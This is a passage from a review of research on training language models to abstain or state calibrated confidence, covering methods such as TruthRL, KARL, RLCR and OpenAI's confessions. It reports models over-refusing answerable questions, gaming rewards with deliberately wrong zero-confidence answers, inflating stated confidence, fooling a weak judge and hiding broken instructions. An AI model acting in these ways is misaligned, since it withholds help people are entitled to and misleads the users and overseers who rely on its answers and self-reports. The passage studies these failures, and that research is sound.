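The formula also assumes a perfect grader. If the grader wrongly rejects a share $f$ of correct answers, answering earns more than abstaining on average only when $p(1-f)$ exceeds the threshold. At λ = 9, a grader that rejects one correct answer in ten reduces the average reward to zero even for a model that is always correct. Wei and colleagues had this problem at λ = 1 when they replaced their language-model grader with exact text matching, which rejects most correct answers because their wording differs from the reference. The trained model abstained on about 96% of questions and got the rest wrong.

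### Labelling what a model doesn't know

The supervised alternative is R-Tuning (Zhang, Diao and Lin, 2023), introduced two years before these reward experiments. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) describes its two stages. The first identifies the questions that a model answers incorrectly, and the second finetunes the model on a dataset in which the target response to those questions is "I don't know". The labels apply only to the model that produced them, so each new model needs a new set.

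The developer must also decide what counts as not knowing. Under Wei and colleagues' 256-sample rule, a question is labelled "I don't know" only if all 256 responses are wrong. If each response has a 1% chance of being right, at least one will be right 92% of the time, so the dataset will usually train the model to answer a question that it nearly always gets wrong. The three-valued reward needs only a reference answer for each question, not these labels.

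Zhang, Diao and Lin report that the ability to refuse carried over to other tasks. This carryover can also make a model refuse too often. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) applied R-Tuning to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using NaturalQuestions, a set of factual questions. The model then declined 88% of the multiple-choice science questions in ARC-Challenge, and its accuracy there fell from 82% to 10%.

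### TruthRL

TruthRL is the three-valued reward with λ = 1. Wei and colleagues (ICML 2026) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on CRAG questions. They tested the models on CRAG and on three datasets not used in training: NaturalQuestions, HotpotQA and MuSiQue. Questions in the last two require facts from several documents. The researchers ran every experiment both with retrieved documents in the prompt and without them.

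The table gives the percentage of questions the model answered right, then the percentage it answered wrong, each averaged over the four sets. The model abstained on nearly all the rest.

| | Llama, documents | Qwen, documents | Llama, memory | Qwen, memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 37.7 / 54.1 | 38.6 / 46.5 | 32.1 / 53.1 | 22.7 / 61.4 |
| R-Tuning | 40.1 / 48.8 | 37.7 / 35.6 | 19.9 / 33.5 | 9.8 / 11.3 |
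| Correctness-only reward | 52.2 / 47.7 | 47.9 / 50.1 | 36.7 / 63.3 | 28.6 / 70.6 |
| Three-valued reward | 44.4 / 18.8 | 37.6 / 14.6 | 31.0 / 20.5 | 18.6 / 12.9 |

For Llama with documents, the three-valued reward cut errors from the untrained model's 54.1% to 18.8% and raised accuracy from 37.7% to 44.4%. The correctness-only reward raised accuracy further, to 52.2%. Compared with that reward, the three-valued reward gave 7.8 points less accuracy but 28.9 points fewer errors. That is a good exchange if a wrong answer does more than about a quarter as much harm as a right answer does good.

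According to its 2025 abstract, TruthRL reduces hallucinations by 28.9% and improves truthfulness by 21.1%. Both figures are percentage-point differences from the correctness-only model in this one setting, and "truthfulness" means the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones. In relative terms, errors fell by 61%.

In the other three settings, accuracy ended 1.0 to 4.1 points below the untrained model's. R-Tuning did worse than TruthRL in all four settings. It came closest with Qwen answering from memory, where it made slightly fewer errors but gave only about half as many right answers.

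TruthRL models still answered too often on some unfamiliar questions. With λ = 1, a model that gets more answers wrong than right would score higher by never answering. TruthRL models got more wrong than right in 5 of the 16 combinations of model, test set and setting. Four of those were on MuSiQue, the hardest set, and none were on CRAG itself. The models had learned to abstain far more often on hard questions, but not often enough on questions harder than the ones they had trained on.

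Two checks support the main result. The same 70B Llama model supplied both the rewards and the final grades, so the policy could have learned to exploit it. But judges from two other model families gave almost the same CRAG error rates (18.2% and 20.2%, compared with 19.4% from the Llama judge). Also, on CRAG questions that almost no method got right, Llama with documents abstained 84.5% of the time, while the correctness-only model got nearly all of them wrong.

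Larger models gained less. On CRAG with documents, training cut the error rate from 45.1% to 21.5% for a 3B Llama, but only from 27.1% to 18.2% for a 32B Qwen, which made fewer errors to begin with.

### Questions that invite a guess, and more elaborate rewards

Questions that include the possible answers, such as "Which is larger, A or B?", can lead a model to guess. Llama answered 39.8% of CRAG's comparison questions wrongly without further training, 43.7% after R-Tuning, and 16.5% after TruthRL.

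Little of this improvement came from abstaining, which rose only from 10.7% to 14.6%, while the share of right answers rose from about 50% to 69%. The 2025 paper doesn't report the correctness-only model's result on these questions, so the improvement may come from reinforcement learning in general and not from the penalty. Judging by the percentages, the set probably had only about 100 questions.

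Wei and colleagues then tried to improve on the simple reward. One version gave "I don't know" a reward of +1 on questions that the 256-sample test had found to be outside the model's knowledge. With documents, Llama's average error rate stayed about the same (18.9% against 18.8%), and right minus wrong fell from 25.6 to 23.2 points. They labeled the questions before training, which may be why the labels didn't help.

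They also tried rewarding the quality of the model's written reasoning, and combined this reward with the main one in three ways. None changed the error rate on CRAG by more than 0.3 points, and all three slightly lowered the right-minus-wrong score. One raised the reasoning score from 56.6 to 59.1.

Training on fresh responses mattered more than any of these refinements. DPO on a fixed set of pairs left the average error rate at 51.1%. Collecting new pairs from the current model and repeating DPO brought it down to 31.7% by the third round, but the rate rose again in the fourth.

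### One model for each penalty

TruthRL fixes λ at 1. Reinforced Hesitation, the method in *Honesty over Accuracy*, uses the same reward but trains a separate model for each penalty. The table shows the results for Qwen3.5-4B on the two hardest levels of MATH. Answers in an unreadable format count as wrong.

| λ | Threshold | Right | Abstained | Wrong | Accuracy among answered questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
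| 0 | 0% | 88.5% | 0.1% | 11.4% | 88.6% |
| 1 | 50% | 87.6% | 6.1% | 6.3% | 93.3% |
| 2 | 67% | 85.8% | 8.2% | 6.1% | 93.4% |
| 5 | 83% | 81.8% | 13.0% | 5.2% | 94.0% |
| 10 | 91% | 62.9% | 34.4% | 2.8% | 95.8% |

Going from λ = 0 to λ = 1 removed nearly half the errors and reduced right answers by less than one point, although 1.4 points of the improvement came from better formatting. After that, the tradeoff worsened steeply. Going from λ = 5 to λ = 10 reduced errors by 2.5 points and right answers by 19 points, a loss of about eight right answers for each error avoided.

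That can still be worthwhile if wrong answers do enough harm. The researchers scored each model under every penalty λ, as the share of answers that were right minus λ times the share that were wrong. With a penalty of 10, the model trained with that penalty scored 0.39 and the model trained without one scored −0.20. But training with the same penalty used for scoring wasn't always best. With a penalty of 2, the model trained at λ = 1 scored very slightly higher than the one trained at λ = 2.

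Separation was much sharper on logic puzzles in which some characters always lie and the rest always tell the truth. Qwen3-1.7B trained with λ = 1 got fewer than 2% of the puzzles wrong, compared with about 15% without a penalty. It declined to answer roughly 10% of the easy puzzles and 60% of the hard ones. At λ = 20 it declined every puzzle, which can also happen at much lower penalties.

A family of models can also be used as a cascade, in which the most cautious model gets each question first and any question it declines goes to the next model. On MATH, a cascade from λ = 10 down to λ = 1 got 88.5% right and 6.9% wrong. The λ = 1 model alone got 87.6% right and 6.3% wrong, so the cascade added almost nothing.

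### Over-refusal

A model over-refuses if it abstains when its chance of being right is above the threshold. *Honesty over Accuracy* lists five puzzles that the unpenalised model solved 86% to 100% of the time. The λ = 10 model solved them 0% to 31% of the time and otherwise abstained. On one puzzle, it followed the same steps as the unpenalised model, then gave up just before the solution because the problem was "getting complicated".

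Of 44 abstentions that the researchers read, 59% cited time or effort, and only 14% described reaching a contradiction or similar dead end. This is probably due in part to the prompt, which told the model to say "I don't know" if it couldn't finish within 4,000 tokens. Even so, the model had often stopped early, and asking again can help. When the researchers repeated each puzzle that the model had declined up to 64 times, the λ = 1 model's share of right answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5%.

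Over-refusal also appears on factual questions. Gao, Huang and colleagues trained the same two models as Wei and colleagues on 19,200 NaturalQuestions examples. They attribute the over-refusal to groups of rollouts that contain only wrong answers and abstentions. In such a group, "I don't know" has a positive advantage under any reward that ranks it above a wrong answer. These groups are common early in training, so the policy can drift towards abstaining before it learns to answer questions it could get right.

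Their method, KARL, makes the abstention reward depend on the group: "I don't know" gets −1, the same as a wrong answer, if any rollout is correct, and +1 if none is. *REIN* (2026) uses the same test of whether the model can answer a question. KARL also trains in two stages. In the first, half the questions use the correctness-only reward, and in the second, all of them use the new one.

The table gives the percentages right, abstained and wrong, all from memory. BioASQ contains biomedical questions, which the models did not train on.

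| | Llama, NaturalQuestions | Llama, BioASQ | Qwen, NaturalQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.7 / 6.0 / 55.3 | 55.8 / 0.3 / 43.9 | 23.0 / 32.5 / 44.5 |
| Correctness-only reward | 56.3 / 0.0 / 43.7 | 66.0 / 0.0 / 34.0 | 37.0 / 0.0 / 63.0 |
| Three-valued, λ = 1 | 34.9 / 53.6 / 11.5 | 39.0 / 57.0 / 4.0 | 11.9 / 83.0 / 5.1 |
| KARL | 42.7 / 40.6 / 16.7 | 57.7 / 32.8 / 9.5 | 26.3 / 49.5 / 24.2 |

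On BioASQ, the Llama model trained with KARL answered a share of the questions 24 percentage points higher than the model trained with the fixed reward, and correct answers made up 77% of the increase. The fixed-reward model had evidently been declining many questions where its chance of being right was well above its 50% threshold. It was also too cautious on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, where it abstained 28% of the time and its accuracy fell from 64.3% to 53.4%. KARL kept accuracy at 62.5%.

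The case is weaker for Qwen on NaturalQuestions. Only 43% of the additional answers were right, so at λ = 1 the model would have done better without them. KARL scores much higher on the paper's own combined metric (51.3 to 26.0) but lower on right minus wrong (2.1 to 6.8).

KARL's reward has a lower threshold built into it. Suppose one rollout in a group of 16 abstains and the other 15 give answers. Ignoring the division by the standard deviation, the abstention's average advantage is positive only if $(1-p)^{15}>p$, or when $p$ is below about 13%. With 8 rollouts, the figure is about 20%. The number of rollouts, which developers usually choose to suit their hardware, therefore helps set the threshold, as λ does.

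Most of KARL's benefit also seems to come from training in two stages. When Llama was trained with the new reward from the start, it got 36.0% right and 14.0% wrong on NaturalQuestions, close to the result for the fixed reward. When the first stage used only the correctness-only reward, the model stopped abstaining entirely and never started again, because GRPO can only reinforce responses that the policy still produces.

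### Using the whole count

KARL treats one correct rollout in 16 the same as 15 in 16. *CalibraRL* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the number of correct answers, $C$, and wrong answers, $W$, among the answered rollouts. From these counts it estimates the probability $q$ that the model's true accuracy on the question is below 50%, assuming that every accuracy was equally likely before seeing the counts. The abstention reward is $0.5(2q-1)$.

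With 2 correct and 6 wrong answers, $q$ is 0.91 and the reward for "I don't know" is 0.41. With 6 correct and 2 wrong, that reward is −0.41. If one rollout is wrong and all the others abstain, it is 0.25, because a single wrong answer is weaker evidence. CalibraRL also penalizes a wrong answer more when the model gave its tokens high probability. The reward for a wrong answer is −1.41 at an average token probability of 0.9 and −1.05 at 0.3.

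The researchers compared this with TruthRL's reward on three question sets, with retrieved passages in every prompt. These averages follow from their published scores.

| | Llama 3 8B, right | Llama 3 8B, wrong | Qwen2.5 7B, right | Qwen2.5 7B, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 32.9% | 30.7% | 39.4% | 35.3% |
| TruthRL | 42.2% | 20.3% | 38.3% | 22.9% |
| CalibraRL | 36.0% | 14.2% | 40.0% | 19.2% |

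CalibraRL improved both figures for Qwen. For Llama, it reduced both right answers and errors by about six points, as a higher λ would also be expected to do.

It isn't clear which part of the method helped Qwen. Removing either the adaptive abstention reward or the confidence penalty lowered the right-minus-wrong score only from 20.9 to about 20. Removing both would leave TruthRL's reward, which scored 15.4. Either part may be enough by itself to produce most of the gain, or the runs may have differed in some other way. Starting from an R-Tuning model made the results worse for both Qwen and Llama.

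### Who should choose λ

The choice of λ depends on how much harm a wrong answer does, which depends on who is asking and why. *Honesty over Accuracy* suggests a λ of 1 for homework help and 100 for medical diagnosis. Training with this reward probably wouldn't work at a λ of 100. The puzzle model refused everything at 20, and if a grader wrongly rejected 1% of correct answers, the expected reward for a correct answer at 100 would be close to zero.

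The value of abstaining also varies. "I don't know" does little harm if the user can ask a doctor instead, but a great deal if the model is the only source of help. A reward of 0 for every abstention doesn't account for this difference.

In practice, the developer chooses one penalty for all users. The formula is a reasonable starting point, but the trained and intended penalties matched only loosely on MATH, so the developer should train at several values and pick a model by its measured error rate and coverage. People who know how serious an error is in their own field, such as staff at a hospital that plans to use the model, are better placed to judge which combination is acceptable, but they can do so only if the developer publishes both numbers.

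Users could state the penalty for a wrong answer in the prompt, so that one penalty wouldn't have to suit everyone, but models need special training to follow it. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, 11 models from 2024 and 2025 answered 1,273 medical exam questions with penalties of up to 100 written in the prompt, and none ever abstained. A model could instead answer every question and give the probability that it is right, so each reader could set their own threshold for accepting the answer.

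## Rewards for stating confidence accurately

If a model gives the probability that each of its answers is correct, a user for whom one wrong answer cancels out nine right ones can ignore answers below 90%, while a user looking for ideas can read them all. This only helps if the probabilities are accurate. Reinforcement learning can reward accurate confidence, but with the most obvious reward, a model can get a higher reward by answering wrongly on purpose.

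### Scoring a stated probability

Suppose an answer has a chance $p$ of being right and the model states a confidence of $q$. A scoring rule assigns a score based on $q$ and whether the answer is right. The rule is strictly proper if the expected score is highest only when $q=p$.

Some rules that look sensible are not proper. One example subtracts the distance between the stated confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 for right and 0 for wrong. With $p=0.3$, a model that honestly states 30% loses 0.42 on average, while one that states 0% loses only 0.30. This rule therefore rewards rounding every probability to 0% or 100%.

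Squaring the distance solves the problem. The result is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for checking forecasts. With a minus sign, so that higher is better, its expected value is

$$-p(1-q)^2-(1-p)q^2=-(q-p)^2-p(1-p)$$

The last term doesn't depend on the stated confidence, and the one before it is zero only when $q=p$, so honesty gives the best expected score. There are many other proper rules. According to *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026), each one corresponds to a strictly convex function. The best-known alternative is the logarithmic score, which is $\log q$ for a right answer and $\log(1-q)$ for a wrong one.

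### Why a deliberate error can pay

The Brier score measures only how well the stated confidence matches whether the answer is right. If an answer has a 30% chance of being right, the model's best expected score is −0.3 × 0.7 = −0.21, which it gets by stating 30%. If it instead gives an answer that is certain to be wrong and states 0%, it scores 0, the highest possible score. With this reward alone, the best policy is therefore to give a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence whenever the model is unsure.

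Adding 1 for a right answer removes the incentive. The expected reward for an honest attempt becomes

$$p-p(1-p)=p^2$$

This expected reward is always at least 0 and rises with $p$, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating the true chance that it is right. If that chance is 30%, an honest attempt earns 0.09 on average, compared with 0 for a deliberate error.

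The correctness reward and the Brier score need the right relative weights. If the Brier score counts double, an honest attempt has an expected reward of $p-2p(1-p)=p(2p-1)$, which is negative when $p$ is below 50%. A deliberate error with zero confidence then earns more, because its reward is 0. The table shows the expected reward for an honest attempt under four rewards, all of which give 0 for such an error.

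| Chance of being right | Brier alone | 1 for correct + Brier | 1 for correct + 2 × Brier | 1 for correct + log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.09 | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| 30% | −0.21 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 50% | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.00 | −0.19 |
| 70% | −0.21 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 90% | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) prove in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that a large enough bonus for correctness works with any bounded proper scoring rule. The logarithmic score has no lower limit, so no fixed bonus is large enough at every level of confidence.

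### RLCR

Damani and colleagues call their method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model reasons, answers, analyzes what could be wrong with its answer, and then states a confidence between 0 and 1. The reward is 1 for a correct answer plus the Brier term at equal weight.

The researchers trained the pretrained model Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, without a KL penalty, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA. Each question came with eight paragraphs. They had removed one of the two paragraphs needed for the answer from a third of the questions, and both from another third, so low confidence was often justified. They tested the model on HotpotQA questions with both paragraphs present and on six other datasets covering facts, science, common sense and mathematics.

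The table compares RLCR with other methods on accuracy, discrimination and calibration error (ECE). The classifier is a second 7B model trained to predict whether the first model's answers are right.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | Discrimination | ECE | Accuracy, other sets | Discrimination | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Correctness-only reward | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
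| … plus classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Brier reward alone | 0.0% | – | 0.00 | 0.0% | – | 0.00 |
| Reward of 0.5 for abstaining | 62.1% | 0.61 | 0.31 | 54.0% | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, RLCR lowered accuracy by about one point and nearly eliminated the calibration error. The model trained only for correctness stated 90% to 100% confidence in almost every answer, right or wrong. The model trained on the Brier reward alone gave empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, as the arithmetic predicts. Its confidence was perfectly calibrated because its answers were always wrong.

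Most of RLCR's improvement over the correctness-only model on HotpotQA came from lowering the average confidence, so the drop in ECE from 0.37 to 0.03 is less impressive than it looks. A model that attached "62% sure" to every answer would be perfectly calibrated and have a Brier score of 0.235, compared with 0.21 for RLCR and 0.37 for the correctness-only model. The rise in discrimination from 0.50 to 0.69 is more useful, because it helps a reader decide which answers to check.

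Outside its training domain, the RLCR model still made large errors in confidence, in both directions. On SimpleQA, where it got only 12% of the questions right, it was far too confident, with an ECE of 0.34 (the correctness-only model's was 0.88). On CommonsenseQA, where it got 91% right, it was underconfident, and its ECE of 0.30 was worse than the correctness-only model's 0.09. The correctness-only model did well there only because it was always nearly certain and happened to be nearly always right.

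One SimpleQA question was about who won the Jerlov Award, an oceanography prize, in 2018. Both trained models made up a winner. The correctness-only model stated 100% confidence in its answer, while the RLCR model stated 25% and noted that the name was not well known in the field. Models trained with RLCR still make such errors but give them low confidence.

Training on mathematics gave similar results. RLCR's accuracy on mathematics was 72.7%, against 72.9% with the correctness-only reward, and its ECE was 0.10, against 0.26. On other subjects, RLCR lowered ECE from 0.49 to 0.25, but its accuracy was 1.6 points lower. The classifier was better than RLCR at separating right answers from wrong ones on mathematics (0.78 against 0.67) but worse on other subjects (0.55 against 0.60).

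The researchers also tried a short round of supervised finetuning on 500 written analyses before the mathematics training. This improved calibration but cut accuracy on other subjects to 43.8%. The model often found the right answer while reasoning and then put an unrelated number in the answer field. A one-line warning in the prompt brought accuracy back up to 49.8%, so most of the loss came from formatting errors.

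The written analysis improves calibration, but less than the reward does. When the researchers told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09 and its responses were less than half as long. Asking the correctness-only model to write an analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. RLCR also worked on two other models, OLMo 2 7B and Qwen3 8B, although Qwen3's ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.36 to 0.23.

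RLCR doesn't directly penalise confidences that contradict each other. If a model gives several different answers to one question over repeated attempts, and only one can be right, its confidences in them should add up to no more than 100%. On HotpotQA, the RLCR model's sums were close to 100%. On unfamiliar datasets they were often higher, though less so than for the correctness-only model.

### Which rewards are safe from gaming

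Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, work out the general conditions. Let a right answer with stated confidence $q$ earn $f(q)$ and a wrong one earn $g(q)$. The argument has three steps:

1. Honest confidence must be optimal, so $p\,f(q)+(1-p)\,g(q)$ must peak at $q=p$. Setting the derivative to zero gives $p\,f'(p)+(1-p)\,g'(p)=0$. It also follows that $f$ can never fall and $g$ can never rise as confidence grows.
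2. A better chance of being right must never lower the expected reward. An honest attempt earns $V(p)=p\,f(p)+(1-p)\,g(p)$. Its derivative is $f(p)-g(p)$, because the other terms cancel by step 1. This difference must not be negative.
3. Since $f$ doesn't fall and $g$ doesn't rise, the difference is smallest at zero confidence. It is therefore enough to check that $f(0)\ge g(0)$.

A right answer given with zero confidence must earn at least as much as a wrong answer given with zero confidence. Under the Brier score alone, the two rewards are −1 and 0, so it fails. RLCR's reward adds a bonus of 1 for a right answer, which makes both rewards 0, so it only just passes. Doubling the Brier score while keeping the bonus makes the rewards −1 and 0 again, so that version fails. The correctness-only reward passes in a weaker sense, since it gives a model no reason to state its confidence either accurately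 or inaccurately.

Damani and colleagues had seen partial evidence of gaming. When they used the logarithmic score in a toy task of guessing the next draw from an unknown distribution, the model almost always gave an invalid answer with zero confidence. On HotpotQA, the model trained with the same reward reached 59.5% accuracy and showed no sign of gaming. Tan and colleagues also found gaming on ordinary datasets. They trained Qwen2.5 3B Instruct with each reward and split the results by difficulty. The table shows accuracy in percent. BigMath and DeepMath are collections of mathematics problems, and the modified HotpotQA has paragraphs missing.

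| Reward | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, hard | Modified HotpotQA, easy | Medium | Hard | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 32.3 | 41.9 | 62.7 | 42.5 | 21.0 | 65.7 |
| 1 for correct + Brier | 31.2 | 39.8 | 63.2 | 41.8 | 20.3 | 65.0 |
| 1 for correct + 2 × Brier | 31.9 | 0.0 | 53.0 | 23.2 | 9.6 | 65.1 |
| 1 for correct + log score | 27.5 | 0.0 | 20.2 | 6.2 | 2.0 | 64.7 |
| Brier alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

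Doubling the Brier weight hardly changed accuracy on the original HotpotQA, but on the modified version the model lost 16% of its correct answers on easy questions and more than half on hard ones. A developer who tested only on the original questions would have missed this. The theory predicts such losses, because a deliberately wrong answer then earns more reward on average than the model's best attempt when the chance of being right is below 50%. The logarithmic score caused larger losses, which is also consistent with the theory, because its threshold is about 65%.

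The model sometimes gamed the reward by replying "Unknown" with zero confidence, which counts as a wrong answer here but which a user would read as an honest abstention. Doubling the Brier weight in effect sets the same 50% threshold for abstaining as the three-valued reward with λ = 1. But that threshold doesn't explain the result on DeepMath, where accuracy fell to zero even on the easy problems. The model trained only for correctness got 53% of those right, so answering must have been worthwhile on at least some of them. Once the policy stopped answering, it presumably had no right answers to learn from.

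A logarithmic score is still safe to use if its weight is small enough and the stated confidence has a lower limit. With a weight of about 0.19 and a limit of roughly 0.5%, accuracy stayed close to that of the model rewarded only for correctness.

### Leaning towards caution

The Brier score penalises overstating a chance as much as understating it by the same amount. In medicine, one might prefer a model that leans towards caution. Tan and colleagues arranged a family of safe rewards from those that favour overconfidence to those that favour underconfidence. The Brier-log hybrid, with $f(q)=q$ and $g(q)=q+\log(1-q)$, is at the cautious end. If the true chance is 70%, stating 90% loses 0.13 in expected reward under the hybrid and stating 50% loses only 0.05, whereas both lose 0.04 under the Brier score.

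Models trained with the more cautious rewards were generally less overconfident, with one exception that the researchers attribute to badly formatted answers. On BigMath, both the Brier reward and the hybrid reward produced well-calibrated models.

A reward can pass the test for gaming and still train a model poorly. On DeepMath, the hybrid gave only 33% accuracy on easy problems and 29% on hard ones, compared with 53% and 42% for the correctness-only reward. RLCR's own reward lost about two points on DeepMath. Both the hybrid and RLCR's reward have the same honest policy as their optimum, so the hybrid's problem must lie in how training moves toward that policy.

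### One reward for every threshold

The three-valued reward is closely related to the Brier score, but it requires a developer to pick one penalty, and so one threshold, for all users. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) first tried to avoid this choice by writing the threshold $t$ into the prompt. Each training question came with a random $t$ and the matching penalty of $t/(1-t)$ for a wrong answer. The model learned to refuse more often overall, but its refusals barely depended on the threshold. It even refused when $t$ was 0 and wrong answers carried no penalty.

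They then had the model state a confidence $q$ and let a program decide for it, accepting the answer if $q$ was at least $t$ and abstaining otherwise. They rescaled the reward to 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and $2t-1$ for abstaining, which keeps the threshold at $t$, and averaged it over all thresholds from 0 to 1. For a right answer the average is

$$\int_0^q 1\,dt+\int_q^1(2t-1)\,dt=2q-q^2=1-(1-q)^2$$

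and for a wrong one it is $-q^2$. This is exactly RLCR's reward. A model trained with it is therefore training for an imagined population of users whose thresholds are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. A different spread gives a different reward, and Tan and colleagues prove that rewards built by averaging over thresholds in this way are safe from gaming. A developer who knows that most users are cautious can give high thresholds more weight.

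Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with PPO on mathematics problems. They also tested whether the reward predicted by PPO's critic, a second network, could serve as the confidence. The calibration error in the table is a smoothed version of ECE.

| | AIME 2024 accuracy | Discrimination | Error | SimpleQA accuracy | Discrimination | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 59.0% | 0.79 | 0.33 | 6.2% | 0.56 | 0.82 |
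| Correctness-only reward | 70.5% | 0.88 | 0.22 | – | – | – |
| … with the critic's prediction | 70.2% | 0.91 | 0.07 | 3.1% | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Averaged reward | 75.5% | 0.96 | 0.03 | 5.8% | 0.70 | 0.46 |

In mathematics, the stated confidence became very informative without loss of accuracy. The apparent gain in accuracy on AIME 2024 may be noise, since the set has only 30 problems. On BeyondAIME, a set of 100 harder problems, discrimination rose from 0.79 with the correctness-only reward to 0.90. The critic did nearly as well with almost no extra computation, but its calibration carried over less well to factual questions.

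The researchers also had the model state a confidence for each step of its solution. Only the final answer had a known label, so they multiplied the step confidences and scored the result as the confidence in the whole solution. This left individual steps overconfident. Ten steps at 80% each multiply to 11%, which may be about right for a wrong solution even though 80% is far too high for its faulty step. Using the lowest confidence instead pushes the model to single out the weakest step. With GPT-5 judging the steps, this raised discrimination between right and wrong steps from 0.62 to 0.79, compared with 0.74 for the product.

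### Does stated confidence measure correctness?

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, questions what a model's stated confidence means. He had eight models answer questions and rate their confidence. Later he showed each model its own answer and asked it to choose between giving that answer to a user and saying "I don't know". He hadn't told the models about this choice when they rated their confidence.

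Stated confidence predicted the later choice much better than it predicted whether the answer was right, by an average of 0.16 on the same 0.5-to-1 scale as discrimination. The probability that a model gave to its chosen option showed no such gap. In the four models that didn't reason before answering, this probability also predicted correctness better than stated confidence did, with discrimination of 0.62 to 0.80 compared with 0.51 to 0.68.

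Some gap is expected because, if a model withholds every answer with low confidence, its confidence will perfectly predict whether it answers, regardless of how well it predicts correctness. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that the option probabilities could explain. The remainder still predicted whether the model answered (median 0.64 across models and datasets) but not whether the answer was correct (0.49). He concludes that stated confidence partly reflects a readiness to commit to an answer, separate from the evidence for it.

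A simpler possible explanation is that a model makes one imperfect estimate of its chance of being right and uses it both to state a confidence and to decide whether to answer. Errors in that estimate would affect the decision but have nothing to do with correctness, producing the same pattern. Evidence from inside the models is harder to explain as a by-product of the test. In Gemma 4 31B, a simple classifier reading the model's internal activations just after the answer predicted the later choice with a discrimination of 0.94, but correctness with only 0.66. Shifting the activations in a direction linked to stated confidence, but not to option probabilities, changed how often the model abstained.

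Either way, the finding is a reason for caution about confidence that hasn't been trained for accuracy. Kumaran tested released models, not ones trained with RLCR or a similar reward, and suggests that training may need to tie confidence more closely to correctness. RLCR rewards that link directly. Repeating his test on a model before and after such training would show whether the gap closes or the model only learns to state lower numbers.

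### From a number to a decision

A confidence threshold for accepting answers can fail badly where calibration is poor. The 4B model that Wu and colleagues trained on mathematics had better discrimination on SimpleQA than Grok 4 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. But a program that accepted its answers at 50% confidence or more would have made the right choice on only 54% of the questions, while rejecting every answer would have been right on 94%. These figures imply that the program would have accepted wrong answers to at least 40% of the questions. Developers therefore need to check thresholds on the kind of question their users will ask.

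Stated confidence can also become less accurate when it is used to make decisions. Suppose training adds a small bonus for answers that users accept, and acceptance rises with stated confidence $q$, so the bonus is $bq$. The confidence that maximizes RLCR's reward plus this bonus is then $p+b/2$ instead of $p$. With $b=0.2$, a model with a 30% chance of being right does best by stating 40%. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* calls this strategic inflation and treats it as a case of Goodhart's law. A chatbot trained on user approval as well as calibration would have the same incentive to overstate its confidence if users prefer confident answers.

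When a question is unanswerable, a model could say "there isn't enough information" with 100% confidence, or guess with nearly 0% confidence. Both can be perfectly calibrated, depending on what the grader accepts, and Tan and colleagues leave open which is better. The first is clearly more helpful to a user, so models that report their confidence still need to learn when a question has no answer.

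### Confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that, after answering, could be asked for a "confession", a report listing the instructions the answer should have followed, whether it followed each one, and any doubts. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and that score never affects the reward for the answer, so a model that cheated can admit it and keep whatever reward the cheating earned. OpenAI researchers compare this to an anonymous tip line that pays people for turning themselves in.

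In both methods, the model assesses its own answer, but the methods handle bad incentives differently. RLCR adds the reward for the answer to the reward for the self-assessment, and relies on weighting them so that honest effort earns a higher total. Confession training keeps the two rewards separate, so a model can't raise its confession score by making its answer worse.

Damani and colleagues tested a similar separation for numerical confidence. Starting from the correctness-only model, they applied the Brier reward only to the analysis and the stated confidence, leaving the answer out of the update. Accuracy held at 62.0% instead of collapsing to zero, and ECE on HotpotQA was 0.08, but discrimination was only 0.53, compared with 0.69 for RLCR. Separation therefore prevented deliberate errors, but the stated confidence did little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. This may be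 partly because the starting model had already learned to be certain of everything.

In tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the GPT-5 model broke an instruction and failed to admit it in 4.4% of cases on average. This percentage includes cases where the model behaved well, so the share of violations it failed to admit must be higher. OpenAI also trained a model with a weak judge that scored both its answers and its confessions. The model learned to fool the judge with its answers, but its confessions became more accurate. OpenAI's explanation is that telling the truth is usually easier than inventing a consistent story.

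Confessions are better suited to revealing broken instructions and shortcuts than factual errors. A model often has some record of cheating, for example in its own reasoning, but it may have no sign that a date it remembers is wrong. OpenAI reports that nearly all the missed confessions came from real confusion, including cases where the model hadn't noticed its mistake. A confession can mention doubts, but the reward doesn't require the model to state a probability that can be checked against an answer key. OpenAI describes the work as a small-scale proof of concept and says confessions reveal bad behaviour without preventing it.

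## Why training a model to abstain can fail, and how it has been repaired

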